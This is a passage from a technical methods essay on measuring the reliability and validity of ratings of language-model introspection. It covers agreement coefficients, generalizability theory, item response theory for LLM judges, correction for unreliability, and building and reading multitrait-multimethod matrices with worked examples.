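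| Ordinal alpha | .73 | How close are they in rank, for any number of raters? | Disagreements next to a crowded category count more |
| ICC, one rater | .75 | How well does one rater's score separate the answers? | Falls if most answers get nearly the same score |
| ICC, average of two | .86 | How well does the average separate them? | Same, but less severe |
| Polychoric correlation | .87 | How strongly are the underlying impressions related? | Less affected if the normal model fits, but unstable with empty cells |

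### Skewed ratings

Introspection ratings are likely to be skewed, because many models answer questions about their inner states with a disclaimer, and rubrics like the one in Experiment 4 score disclaimers as 1. In a made-up example with yes/no ratings of 100 answers, two raters both say "no" to 90, both say "yes" to 2 and disagree about 8, with four disagreements in each direction. Exact agreement is .92 and kappa is .29. If both had said "no" to 46 and "yes" to 46, with the same 8 disagreements, exact agreement would still be .92, but kappa would be .84.

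The low kappa here reflects real disagreement, although researchers sometimes dismiss a low kappa in skewed data as a quirk of the formula. At least one rater said "yes" to ten answers, and both said "yes" to only two of those. The raters are good at recognising disclaimers but poor at identifying introspective answers, which is the purpose of the rating.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the difference between exact agreement and kappa in a study of 21 model judges, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie, every judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points below its exact agreement. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, matched the human label 84.8% of the time but had a kappa of .49.

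Chance correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap between exact agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues give a chance rate of about one third, at which exact agreement of .80 to .85 would produce a kappa of .70 to .78. Their exact agreement excludes comparisons that people called a tie, but their kappa apparently includes them, which would mean the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. The results for RewardBench, which has no ties, fit the formula much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of its labels, which implies a kappa of .91 at a chance rate of one half, and the reported kappa is .90. Reporting kappa next to exact agreement is still good advice, provided that both use the same items.

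Skew can also reverse a comparison between two rated traits. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), three psychology students rated 300 questionnaire items on 7-point scales. One scale measured how far an item concerned the respondent's inner life, and another measured how far it expressed a belief about other people or the world. The students rated questionnaire items, not model answers, but inner-life content is close to what Experiment 4's rubric rewards.

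| Trait | Ordinal alpha | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner-life content | .645 | .700 | .875 |
| Beliefs and judgments | .481 | .809 | .927 |

The students agreed better about inner life according to alpha, but better about beliefs according to either ICC. For beliefs, the three students gave the lowest score to 63%, 23% and 10% of the items. Ordinal alpha penalises this disagreement heavily because it puts a large distance between a 1 and a 2 when many scores are low. The ICC counts the same difference as one point out of six, and the consistency form used here also ignores differences between the students' averages. The items that were clearly about beliefs probably raise the ICC too, since each student gave a 7 to between 10% and 13% of the items.

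*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the usual thresholds for alpha are .667 for tentative conclusions and .80 for strong ones. The inner-life ratings fall just short of the lower threshold, although their average ICC of .875 sounds excellent. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), one panel's ratings had an alpha of .443 and an average ICC of .888. A researcher who chooses the coefficient after seeing the results could therefore describe the same ratings as either weak or excellent.

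### Repeats, prompts and judges

Running a judge again on the same answers is the easiest reliability check to do and to pass. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of .992 on MT-Bench, the highest in Norman and colleagues' study, but it favoured one of the two positions in about 69% of its verdicts, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability of .988 and favoured one position in about 62% of its verdicts. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect repeat reliability. Similarly, a judge that always gives a high score for "I notice" will do so each time researchers repeat the test.

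Generalizability theory treats repeats as one source of error among several. It splits the variance in scores into parts due to the answers, the raters, the prompts, the repeats and their combinations. For scores averaged over n_p prompts, n_j judges and n_r repeats, the generalizability coefficient is:

G = σ²_a / (σ²_a + σ²_ap/n_p + σ²_aj/n_j + σ²_apj/(n_p n_j) + σ²_e/(n_p n_j n_r))

The first term, σ²_a, is the variance between answers. The next two measure how much the ranking of answers changes between prompts and between judges, σ²_apj measures changes specific to particular combinations of prompt and judge, and σ²_e is the variation between repeats. Differences in overall strictness don't appear because they leave the ranking unchanged. If the level of the scores matters, a second coefficient, Φ, includes differences in strictness in the error.

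*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated data, in which three judges score 120 short texts using four wordings of the same rubric and five repeats, for 7,200 ratings. The variance is 1.089 for texts, .052 for texts by prompts, .154 for texts by judges, .072 for texts by prompts by judges and .108 for repeats. With one prompt and one judge, alpha across repeats is about .93, but G for a single rating is 1.089 / (1.089 + .052 + .154 + .072 + .108) = .74, and Φ is .67. Alpha is higher because each judge's idiosyncrasies stay the same from one run to the next and are therefore counted as signal.

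Dividing calls among prompts and judges therefore raises G more than repeating the same call. Five repeats with one prompt and one judge raise it from .74 to .78, while four calls divided between two prompts and two judges raise it to .88. The 24 or so repeats suggested earlier would give a precise average for only one judge under one prompt. The actual variances for introspection ratings could be quite different from Kishore's invented ones. A pilot with two or three judges and a few rubric wordings would estimate them, but only roughly, because three judges are too few to estimate the variance between judges well.

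Researchers also need to decide whether their claim covers all capable judges or only the judges they used. With four prompts and three judges, G is .93 for the broader claim and .98 for the narrower one.

Real ratings provide some support for this. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score student essays at least three times each. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between .47 and .56, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but not more accurate.

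For claims about whole models, collecting more answers doesn't reduce the error from judges' disagreement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats the model, not the answer, as the thing measured. If one judge likes Claude's way of describing itself and another prefers GPT's, that disagreement stays the same size with 50 questions or 5,000, and only more judges can average it out. Ignoring it is more misleading with a large sample. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that, for user comparisons of chatbots, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt contained the right value less often as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from using a particular judge and prompt remained.

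### What a reliability coefficient owes to the answers

In classical test theory, a score is a true score plus error, and reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true scores. Reliability therefore depends on how much the answers differ. In the worked example, the ICC for one rater was .465 / (.465 + .152) = .75. If the same raters made the same errors on answers with a third of the true-score variance, the ICC would fall to .155 / (.155 + .152) = .50. A sample that mixes flat disclaimers with vivid accounts of inner conflict will produce high reliability, even if the raters can barely tell one vivid account from another.

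Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how far this can go. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had put the answers together from known statements, so the correct verdicts were certain. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge was wrong about 4.72% of the items. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard coefficient for yes/no items:

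KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

Here K is the number of items, p_j is the share of answers that pass item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for the correct verdicts. The .52 is therefore not a measure of the judge's reliability, since a judge that made no mistakes would get almost the same value. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how much the answers varied.

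The near-identical values are partly a coincidence. Random errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about .47, but this judge's errors clustered within answers. An answer that gets several undeserved passes looks like a consistently better answer, so the errors raised the coefficient. A judge that passes an answer on every introspection item because of its tone would have the same effect.

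Zhu's other two statistics concern pass/fail decisions. At a pass mark of five items, the judge made the correct decision 92.8% of the time. The dependability index Φ(λ), a variant of Φ for a given pass mark, was .60, and the Livingston–Lewis estimate of accuracy was .81. The same statistics were only .54 and .78 when computed from the correct verdicts. Both can be useful, but neither measures how often the judge is right. Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis counts the choice of these ten items, from all those the checklist might have had, as a source of error.

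Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself needs either correct labels or variation in the judge's instructions. The study's most informative result is a simple comparison with the labels, which showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. The study covers one judge and a fairly artificial task, but its argument about KR-20 follows from the formula. The study is another reason to test introspection with questions that have an answer key.

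Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do vary the instructions. Item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, models each score as a probability. The version for ordered ratings is the graded response model:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

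Here θ_j is the underlying quality of answer j. For prompt p, β_pk is the cut-point for a score of k or more, and α_p (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) is how sharply the scores respond to quality. Like the polychoric correlation, the model uses cut-points on a hidden scale, so it doesn't assume equal steps. Choi and colleagues compared an original prompt with three versions that had typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They calculated how much the spread of θ within each score changed across prompts, and they accept a coefficient of variation below .10. Their second measure, marginal reliability, is the variance of the estimated θ divided by the sum of that variance and the estimation error. It should be above .70.

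None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o did well on the relevance of summaries, with a coefficient of variation of .05 and a marginal reliability of .92. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a marginal reliability of .94 on one image task, but its coefficient of variation was 1.32. Detailed instructions mostly made judges less sensitive to the prompt. On three criteria for dialogue, a 5-point scale gave higher marginal reliability than a 3-point scale, but a 7-point scale gave no consistent further gain. This mildly supports using a 5-point scale in an introspection rubric.

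Choi and colleagues say that a judge with low marginal reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this coefficient also depends on how much the answers vary, and the objection seems right. All seven judges had reliabilities between .34 and .53 when rating whether a dialogue response was understandable, a yes/no criterion. If nearly all the responses were understandable, even an excellent judge would have little to distinguish. Calling θ the "genuine quality" of an answer is also a problem, because the model estimates it from the judge's own scores. If a judge gives reflective phrasing higher scores under every prompt, reflective answers will get a high θ.

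### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Errors in two measures usually make the correlation between them smaller. Charles Spearman proposed a correction in 1904:

r_corrected = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures. If judged introspection correlates .45 with a behavioural test, and the reliabilities are .70 and .80, the corrected correlation is .45 / √.56 = .60. This estimates what the correlation would be if both measures had no random error. The correction helps compare correlations between measures that differ in reliability, as in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

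The correction becomes misleading when reliability is low. With reliabilities of .30 and .40, the same .45 would become 1.30, which is impossible for a correlation. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. The earlier hypothetical correlation was .50 across 25 models, with an interval from .13 to .75. If the reliabilities were .50 and .60, the correction would raise the correlation to .91 without adding any information about the models, and the interval would widen to between .24 and 1.37, even before allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities.

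The reliability in the formula must also describe the score used in the correlation, so an average over three raters needs the reliability of that average. Using the lower reliability of a single rater would inflate the corrected correlation. Repeat reliability is usually too high because it leaves out error from the choice of judge and prompt, so using it would make the correction too small.

The correction formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If human raters and a model judge both give higher scores to longer answers, part of their observed correlation is shared error, and the correction inflates that part too.

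### Agreement on the wrong rule

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example for anyone who plans to measure hedging as a rival trait. Two raters coded factual answers from five models as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). On the 359 answers that both coded, kappa was .498. The raters then re-read the registered definitions and scored the answers again, which their protocol allowed them to do once. Kappa rose to 1.0, meaning they agreed on every answer.

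The improvement may well be real. The definitions rely on particular words and include a default for plain statements, so careful raters could apply them almost mechanically. The improvement suggests that the disagreement in the first round came from carelessness or different readings of the rubric, rather than from hedging being inherently hard to judge. But the raters had already seen these answers, so a kappa of 1.0 doesn't show how well they would agree on new ones. A fresh set of 100 answers would have been a better test.

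The same raters had a kappa of .853 on whether answers were correct, which most researchers would accept without further checks. Many replies in the study only asked for missing information, such as which team a question was about. These were abstentions under the rubric, but both raters marked all 19 in their shared sample as incorrect. Sadi and colleagues found the problem by comparing the labels with the rubric's categories, and changed 247 labels across the full dataset. Two people rating introspection could just as easily agree on a 1 for "I don't have feelings" when the rubric is for scoring the statement's accuracy.

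### What to report

The choice of main coefficient should follow from how the study will use the scores. If it compares average scores between conditions or models, absolute agreement matters. If it only correlates the scores with something else, consistency is enough. For 1-to-5 ratings, ordinal alpha is a reasonable default for agreement because it handles several raters and missing scores, with an ICC for the reliability of the averages that go into the analysis. The report should include:

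- The full table of scores for each pair of raters, or at least how often each rater used each score. Readers can calculate most other agreement statistics from the full table.
- Exact agreement and the main coefficient for each trait, on the same answers. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole models where there are enough of them.
- The exact form of any ICC: single or average, consistency or absolute agreement, and the number of raters.
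- Agreement across repeats, prompts and judges as separate figures, with the variance components if the design allows them.
- The spread of the scores within each condition, and reliability within conditions as well as overall.
- The judge's rates of false passes and false fails wherever an answer key exists.
- Agreement before and after any rescoring, with the reason for it and a result on fresh answers.
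- The uncorrected correlation next to any corrected one, with the reliabilities used.

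## Building and reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Agreement statistics describe one scale at a time, so they can't show whether raters agree about introspection or about another trait, such as hedging. A multitrait-multimethod matrix can help because it tabulates the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods.

### The cells and the criteria

Campbell and Fiske, who introduced the matrix, treat each score as a combination of a trait and a method, such as hedging as rated by people. Two scores can share the trait, the method, both or neither, so the matrix has four kinds of cell:

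- Same trait, same method: the reliabilities, on the main diagonal.
- Same trait, different methods: the evidence for convergent validity, which Campbell and Fiske call the validity diagonal.
- Different traits, same method ("heterotrait-monomethod"): for example, a judge's introspection scores with its hedging scores. Halo raises these correlations.
- Different traits, different methods ("heterotrait-heteromethod"): for example, judged introspection with human-rated hedging. These correlations are the baseline for the validity diagonal.

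The design needs at least two traits and two methods. With only one method, a high correlation between introspection and hedging could come from the traits or from the rater's habits. The second trait provides a baseline for judging how strongly two methods' scores for the same trait correlate.

Campbell and Fiske then ask four things of the matrix:

1. The correlations on the validity diagonal should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
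2. Each should be higher than the correlations in its row and column between scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships in every part of the matrix.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second, though it may look too obvious to need stating. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive correlated .63 to .78 with one another. Peer ratings of each trait correlated only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same trait, and drive was the only trait for which this correlation exceeded its baseline.

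Campbell and Fiske expected most measures to fail the third criterion, and they considered comparisons across methods the most generally relevant evidence. It therefore makes sense to look first at the second criterion, which uses those comparisons.

### A constructed matrix

Suppose that three people and a model judge rate 300 answers for introspection (I), hedging (H) and verbosity (V). The human score is the average over the three people. In this constructed matrix, reliabilities are in parentheses and the validity diagonal is in bold:

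| | Human I | Human H | Human V | Judge I | Judge H | Judge V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human I | (.70) | | | | | |
| Human H | .45 | (.80) | | | | |
| Human V | .35 | .30 | (.90) | | | |
| Judge I | **.50** | .52 | .40 | (.90) | | |
| Judge H | .48 | **.60** | .26 | .70 | (.90) | |
| Judge V | .42 | .28 | **.65** | .65 | .45 | (.90) |

The validity diagonal looks good. The introspection correlation is .50, with a 95% confidence interval of .41 to .58 if the 300 answers are independent. A paper that reported only this number could call it convergent validity. It is also higher than the correlations in older data on people that Campbell and Fiske thought typical of the best personality ratings. In those data, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at only .31 to .46 for the best traits.

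In the Judge I row, judged introspection also correlates .52 with human-rated hedging, so people's hedging ratings predict the judge's introspection scores at least as well as their introspection ratings do (.50). The 95% interval for the .02 difference runs from about −.08 to .12, and a study would need roughly 7,000 independent answers to distinguish a difference that small from zero. But the second criterion requires the correlation with human-rated introspection to be the higher of the two, and these data don't suggest that it is.

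Noise may explain part of this failure, since people rated introspection less reliably than hedging. Correcting the two correlations for unreliability gives .63 and .61, which reverses their order but leaves them almost equal. Hedging and verbosity pass the second criterion easily.

The judge also fails the third criterion. Its introspection scores correlate .70 with its hedging scores and .65 with its verbosity scores, both well above .50. The human scores meet this criterion for all three traits.

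The matrix meets the fourth criterion perfectly. In every part of it, introspection and hedging correlate most strongly, introspection and verbosity come next, and hedging and verbosity correlate least. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, measure this consistency by correlating the two methods' lists of trait correlations. Here the result is .87, but it comes from only three pairs of numbers. The agreement between people and the judge also does little to show that introspection is distinct if they agree that introspection and hedging are nearly the same.

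Marsh and colleagues also compare the average correlation between traits within each method, which is .60 for the judge and .37 for people. The difference suggests more halo in the judge's scores, although the judge's higher reliability also contributes. After correction for unreliability, the correlation between introspection and hedging is .60 within the human ratings, .60 and .61 across methods, and .78 within the judge's ratings. The judge therefore seems to raise this correlation by about .17, with no visible increase from the human raters.

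Introspection and hedging scores correlate highly even when one comes from people and the other from the judge, so fixing the judge's halo effect wouldn't solve the main problem. Campbell and Fiske saw the matrix as a guide to what to improve next, including which concepts need sharper definitions. Here, both people and the judge probably need a rubric that explains how introspection differs from hedging.

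### How separable is separable enough?

One number can summarise the overlap between two traits. For introspection and hedging, it is the average correlation across both traits and methods, divided by the geometric mean of the two correlations on the validity diagonal:

((.48 + .52) / 2) / √(.50 × .60) = .50 / .55 = .91

The ratio estimates the correlation between the traits. It would be 1 if human and judge ratings of different traits correlated as strongly as their ratings of the same trait. Noise in any of the four scores lowers the numerator and denominator by about the same proportion, so low reliability can't explain the .91 for introspection and hedging. In these ratings, the two traits are barely separable. The ratio is .72 for introspection and verbosity and .43 for hedging and verbosity.

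This calculation has the same form as the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which researchers mostly apply to questionnaires, with items in place of methods. The numerator is the average correlation between items from different scales, and the denominator is the geometric mean of the average correlations within each scale. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) replaced the arithmetic averages with geometric ones in *HTMT2*, because the original assumes all items reflect the trait equally strongly. Both versions give .91 for the constructed matrix.

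Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, object that the name is misleading. They prove that the original ratio is the long-used correlation corrected for unreliability, under the strict assumption that all items are equally good. Since the items normally come from one questionnaire, the ratio has little to do with multiple methods. This doesn't affect the .91, which compares people with a judge, but it would matter if a researcher had one judge answer five questions about introspection and five about hedging. Suppose the average correlation is .30 between the scales and .60 within each, for a ratio of .50. If halo adds .20 to every correlation, the ratio rises to .63 without any change in the traits.

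Researchers disagree about how high a ratio is acceptable. The usual cut-offs are .85 and .90, and .91 fails both. But Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, list proposed limits for the correlation between two constructs that range from .70 to .95, and they consider all of them arbitrary. Simulations can't settle the matter, because their designers must first decide which true correlations are acceptable. In one simulation they discuss, the designers treated .75 as acceptable and .90 as unacceptable, and found that a cut-off of .85 worked well.

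Pieters and colleagues accept a correlation of 1 as a principled limit, since perfectly correlated traits can't be distinct, but this limit is very lenient. In their example with two three-item scales, the confidence interval includes 1 only if the correlation exceeds about .92 with 100 respondents, or .98 with 1,000. They therefore add the stricter standard that the correlation should be below the square root of each scale's reliability, because a trait should have more in common with its own measure than with another trait. The human introspection score has a reliability of .70, so the limit would be .84, and the correlation of .91 exceeds it.

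Rönkkö and Cho prefer to treat discriminant validity as a matter of degree. They classify a correlation between .90 and 1 as a moderate problem and one statistically indistinguishable from 1 as a severe problem. This seems more sensible than a cut-off, especially as the ratio is uncertain. With 300 independent answers, the 95% interval around .91 runs from roughly .83 to 1.00, so we can't tell from the data which kind of problem this is.

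Rönkkö and Cho also insist that discriminant validity is a property of measures, not constructs. A ratio of .91 means that these ratings don't separate introspection from hedging, but other measures might.

Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a study of 166 people in which peer ratings of intelligence correlated .46 with an objective measure of intelligence and also .46 with an objective measure of effort. Peer ratings of effort correlated .40 with measured effort and .29 with measured intelligence. The ratio of the average cross-trait correlation to the average same-trait correlation is therefore .87, but the two objective measures correlated only .10. Intelligence and effort were probably quite distinct, and the peers were giving credit for effort when they rated intelligence. Human and model raters could similarly confuse introspection with hedging. If both do, only a method that doesn't involve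 judgment, such as the behavioural test and hedge count suggested earlier, would show the difference.

### Factor models

Campbell and Fiske thought summary statistics were premature in 1959 and recommended careful inspection of the matrix. Later researchers wanted a model that would divide each score into its sources. Confirmatory factor analysis does this by assuming a set of hidden factors and estimating how strongly each score depends on them. The natural model for this design is:

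score = λ × trait + γ × method + error

The loadings λ and γ give the strength of the trait's and the method's influence. In this correlated-trait–correlated-method model, trait factors can correlate with one another, and so can method factors, but traits don't correlate with methods. With standardised scores, λ² is the share of variance from the trait and γ² is the share from the method.

The model can't be fitted to the constructed matrix because it has 22 unknowns (12 loadings, 6 error variances, 3 correlations between traits and 1 between methods), while six scores provide only 21 pieces of information (6 variances and 15 correlations). A third method would provide 45 pieces of information for 33 unknowns, which is another reason to include more than people and a judge.

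Even with enough methods, the model often fails. Marsh and colleagues describe estimates that never settle, negative error variances and impossible correlation matrices, sometimes in data that researchers had simulated from the model itself. A simple case shows one reason. Suppose every score has the same trait loading and the same method loading. However many traits and methods there are, the matrix then contains only three different correlations, and the model has four unknowns to explain them. If the correlations are .60 for the same trait across methods, .55 for different traits within a method and .40 for different traits across methods, both of these solutions fit perfectly:

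| | Variance from trait | Variance from method | Correlation between traits | Correlation between methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solution 1 | .60 | .15 | .67 | 0 |
| Solution 2 | .20 | .55 | 0 | .73 |

In the first solution, introspection and hedging are related, and people and the judge share no bias. In the second, the traits are unrelated, and people and the judge share a large bias. No amount of data from this design could show which solution is right. Real loadings are never exactly equal, so the model usually has a unique solution in principle, but when they are close to equal, small chance differences in the sample can change the estimates a lot.

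Campbell and Fiske had faced the same ambiguity without a formal model. In one matrix, verbal and pictorial tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge all correlated substantially, and one analyst attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor. That factor could have reflected workshop experience or skill at multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could interpret it without more different methods and more independent traits.

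Campbell and Fiske advised including at least two traits that should be unrelated. An experimenter studying introspection could flip a coin to decide which answers open with a polite greeting, and have every rater score politeness as well. The coin flip would make politeness unrelated to the accuracy of the self-report. If human-rated politeness still correlated with judged introspection, the correlation would have to come from the raters or from chance.

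Researchers have also tried simpler factor models. One assumes that the method factors are uncorrelated, which rules out shared bias. Another replaces the method factors with correlated errors. A third drops the factor for one method and treats that method as the reference. If people are the reference, each trait is defined as whatever people's ratings of it measure, and the judge's method factor contains what is left over in the judge's scores.

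For introspection and hedging alone, the reference version has six unknowns and six correlations, so it can be solved by hand. The correlation between the traits is the same .91 as before. With people as the reference, .48 × .52 / .45 = .55 of the judge's .70 comes from the traits, and the other .15 is specific to the judge. With the judge as the reference, .36 of people's .45 comes from the traits and .09 is specific to people. The choice of reference determines whose habits count as error. People are the obvious choice if the aim is to replace human raters with a cheaper judge, but any mistake they share with the judge then counts as part of the trait. If the aim is to measure accuracy, a behavioural test would be a better reference.

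Marsh and colleagues note that even experts disagree about which factor model to use. Their own approach has no method factors. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items, use factor analysis only to remove random error, and then test Campbell and Fiske's criteria as differences between average correlations. In their example, 18,047 students answered questions about traits such as interest and self-concept in five school subjects, which served as the methods. Correlations averaged .43 for the same trait in different subjects and .15 for different traits in different subjects, a difference of .28 with a standard error of .003. The difference for the third criterion was only .04.

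This is probably the best option for introspection ratings because it avoids the unstable models and still gives each comparison a confidence interval. It needs several items for each trait, which a rubric of separate yes/no questions would supply. But an introspection study is unlikely to have 18,047 independent answers, so its intervals will be far wider.

### The single-factor bound

A simpler check needs only three scores and no software. Suppose one factor F is the only thing that three standardised scores have in common:

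x₁ = aF + e₁, x₂ = bF + e₂, x₃ = cF + e₃

The loadings a, b and c are all between 0 and 1, and the errors are unrelated to F and to one another. Each correlation is then the product of two loadings:

r₁₂ = ab, r₁₃ = ac, r₂₃ = bc

Multiplying the first two gives r₁₂ × r₁₃ = a²bc = a² × r₂₃. Since a² can't be more than 1, r₂₃ must be at least r₁₂ × r₁₃. The same argument works for the other two pairs, so each correlation has to be at least the product of the other two.

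Suppose a judge's introspection scores correlate .60 with human introspection ratings and .60 with word count. If a single factor explains all three, the human ratings must correlate at least .36 with word count. If that correlation is only .10, the judge's scores must reflect at least two things, one shared with the human ratings and one shared with word count. Random error in the scores can't produce this result in a large sample, because it only reduces their loading on the factor. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* applies this lower bound to self-reports, human ratings and judge ratings.

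Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. In the constructed matrix, the pairwise correlations among judged introspection, human-rated introspection and human-rated hedging are .50, .52 and .45, each well above the product of the other two. A single factor with loadings of .76, .66 and .68 would reproduce all three exactly. These correlations therefore don't show that introspection and hedging are different things, though the two could be.

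A fourth score makes the test stricter. With four scores and one factor, there are three ways to divide the scores into two pairs, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs should give the same result each time. For introspection and hedging as rated by people and the judge, the products are:

- .50 × .60 = .30 for the pairs with the same trait
- .48 × .52 = .25 for the pairs that share neither
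- .45 × .70 = .32 for the pairs with the same rater

The square root of .25 / .30 is .91, the same ratio as before. The ratio therefore measures how far the data are from a single factor, and here the distance is small.

### Few models and related models

All the intervals so far assume 300 independent answers. If the data were instead the averages of 25 models, the interval around a ratio of .91 would run from roughly .66 to 1.25, so the traits could be fairly distinct or identical. The difference between the .52 and the .50 would have an interval of about ±.34. In the word-count example, the human correlation fell .26 short of the bound, and the interval for that shortfall would run from about .02 to .50.

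Counting how many criteria pass is also unreliable with so few models. If the true correlation is .60 for the same trait and .40 for the baseline, the baseline correlation will still come out higher in about one in eight samples of 25 models. With three traits and two methods, each value on the validity diagonal has four such comparisons, so a good measure will often fail at least one. A poor measure can also pass by chance, and a study that reports only that the criteria were met doesn't show how easily the result could have been different.

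Models from the same developer often share training data and a house style, which can distort correlations across models. Suppose a study has five models from each of four developers, and one developer trains its models to hedge and to talk about their own limits. The correlation between introspection and hedging across the 20 models could then come almost entirely from that developer's five models. Resampling whole developers would account for this, but four developers are too few to give a useful confidence interval.

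A simple check is to recalculate the matrix leaving out each developer's models in turn. In the study of 25 models, when this was done for the questionnaire, only the verbosity factor changed badly, and only when OpenAI's four models were left out. It also helps to report the correlations among each developer's models, where there are enough models to calculate them.

The choice of answers can distort the matrix in a similar way. A narrow range of scores lowers both correlations and reliability, and Campbell and Fiske warn that the distortion is worst when the range is narrow for only some traits. If most answers in a sample are disclaimers with the same low introspection score but very different lengths, introspection scores will have low correlations with everything, unlike verbosity scores. The matrix would then make verbosity look like the better measure because of how the answers were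 sampled.

### When the traits really are related

Requiring a low correlation between introspection and hedging could lead an experimenter to reject a good measure. Hedging is sometimes accurate, so the two may correlate because one causes the other.

Campbell and Fiske's criteria allow traits to be related. The fourth even assumes that they will be, and requires only that the pattern of relationships be stable. Rönkkö and Cho likewise reject any requirement that the correlation be zero. But a real relationship doesn't excuse a failure of the second criterion. Campbell and Fiske expected assertiveness and talkativeness to be related in their personality data, but still thought psychologists should be able to tell them apart. People's ratings of their own assertiveness correlated .48 with their teammates' ratings of their talkativeness. This was higher than the agreement between self and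 teammates on either trait (.46 and .43), and Campbell and Fiske counted it as a problem even though these were two of their best traits.

If self-knowledge causes hedging, the two should correlate only on questions where the model's behaviour is mixed, as in the table of rival traits. The simpler explanation doesn't predict this. A researcher can check by calculating the matrix separately for those questions and for questions where the model behaves the same way every time. If judged introspection correlates .70 with hedging in both sets, the judge is almost certainly responding to the wording.

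Another option is to compare how the two scores relate to a third variable. Pieters and colleagues describe this as indirect evidence that two constructs differ. If judged introspection predicts how well a model's self-reports match its behaviour and judged hedging doesn't, the introspection score contains information that the hedging score lacks, even if the two correlate .70. This is weaker evidence about how much the traits overlap, but it is arguably the more important result for an introspection score.

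### A proposal for language models

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, May 2026) proposed organising the evaluation of language models around multitrait-multimethod matrices. The paper represents each answer as a point in a space of meanings or political positions, and expresses nine existing measures as distances or areas in that space. For example, the Paraphrase Instability Score is the average distance of a model's answers from their centre when the question is reworded. The paper sorts the measures under three traits (instability, position and coverage) and treats ways of changing the prompt, such as paraphrase, translation or a persona, as the methods.

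Using prompt changes as methods is a good idea. A trait that appears only in English, or only under one wording, is partly a product of the method, and researchers can apply many such changes with little effort. Sakhawat and colleagues also score judges by the share of their verdicts that flip after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of two answers. An introspection study could easily use the same score.

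The proposal isn't a multitrait-multimethod matrix in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because its cells contain names of measures instead of correlations. Sakhawat and colleagues also report no new data, so none of the four criteria can be applied to it. Nor does the main table cross traits with methods. For instance, it uses paraphrase only to measure instability, and prompts about contested issues only to measure coverage. A later grid crosses three traits with four methods, but its cells hold different kinds of quantity, such as a distance in one and a variance in another.

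Sakhawat and colleagues' treatment of instability is also confusing. They define it as how much a model's answers change when the method changes, which makes it method variance by definition, yet they count it as one of the three traits. The same change can't be both within a single analysis, although one researcher may treat as a trait what another treats as a method.

Sakhawat and colleagues also assume that the three traits are unrelated, and claim that a sound matrix requires this. Campbell and Fiske do not require it, and the matrix is supposed to test whether traits are separable. The assumption fits poorly with a result that Sakhawat and colleagues themselves cite, a correlation of −.41 between political slant and pluralism, which belong to two of the supposedly unrelated traits.

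The limits they do acknowledge are more practical. The distances depend on the model that converts text into points, so its errors can look like instability in the model under test. Running every prompt change for every trait also takes a lot of computation. They exclude arithmetic, logic and code, where a tiny change in wording can reverse the meaning. Self-reports can have the same problem, because "I would take the risk" and "I wouldn't take the risk" could easily end up close together.

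Building the proposed matrix would mean giving each model in a group one score for each trait under each prompt change, then correlating those scores across models. For introspection, the traits could be self-report accuracy and amount of hedging, each measured with direct questions, paraphrases and a second language.

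## When human and model raters agree, and when they share an error

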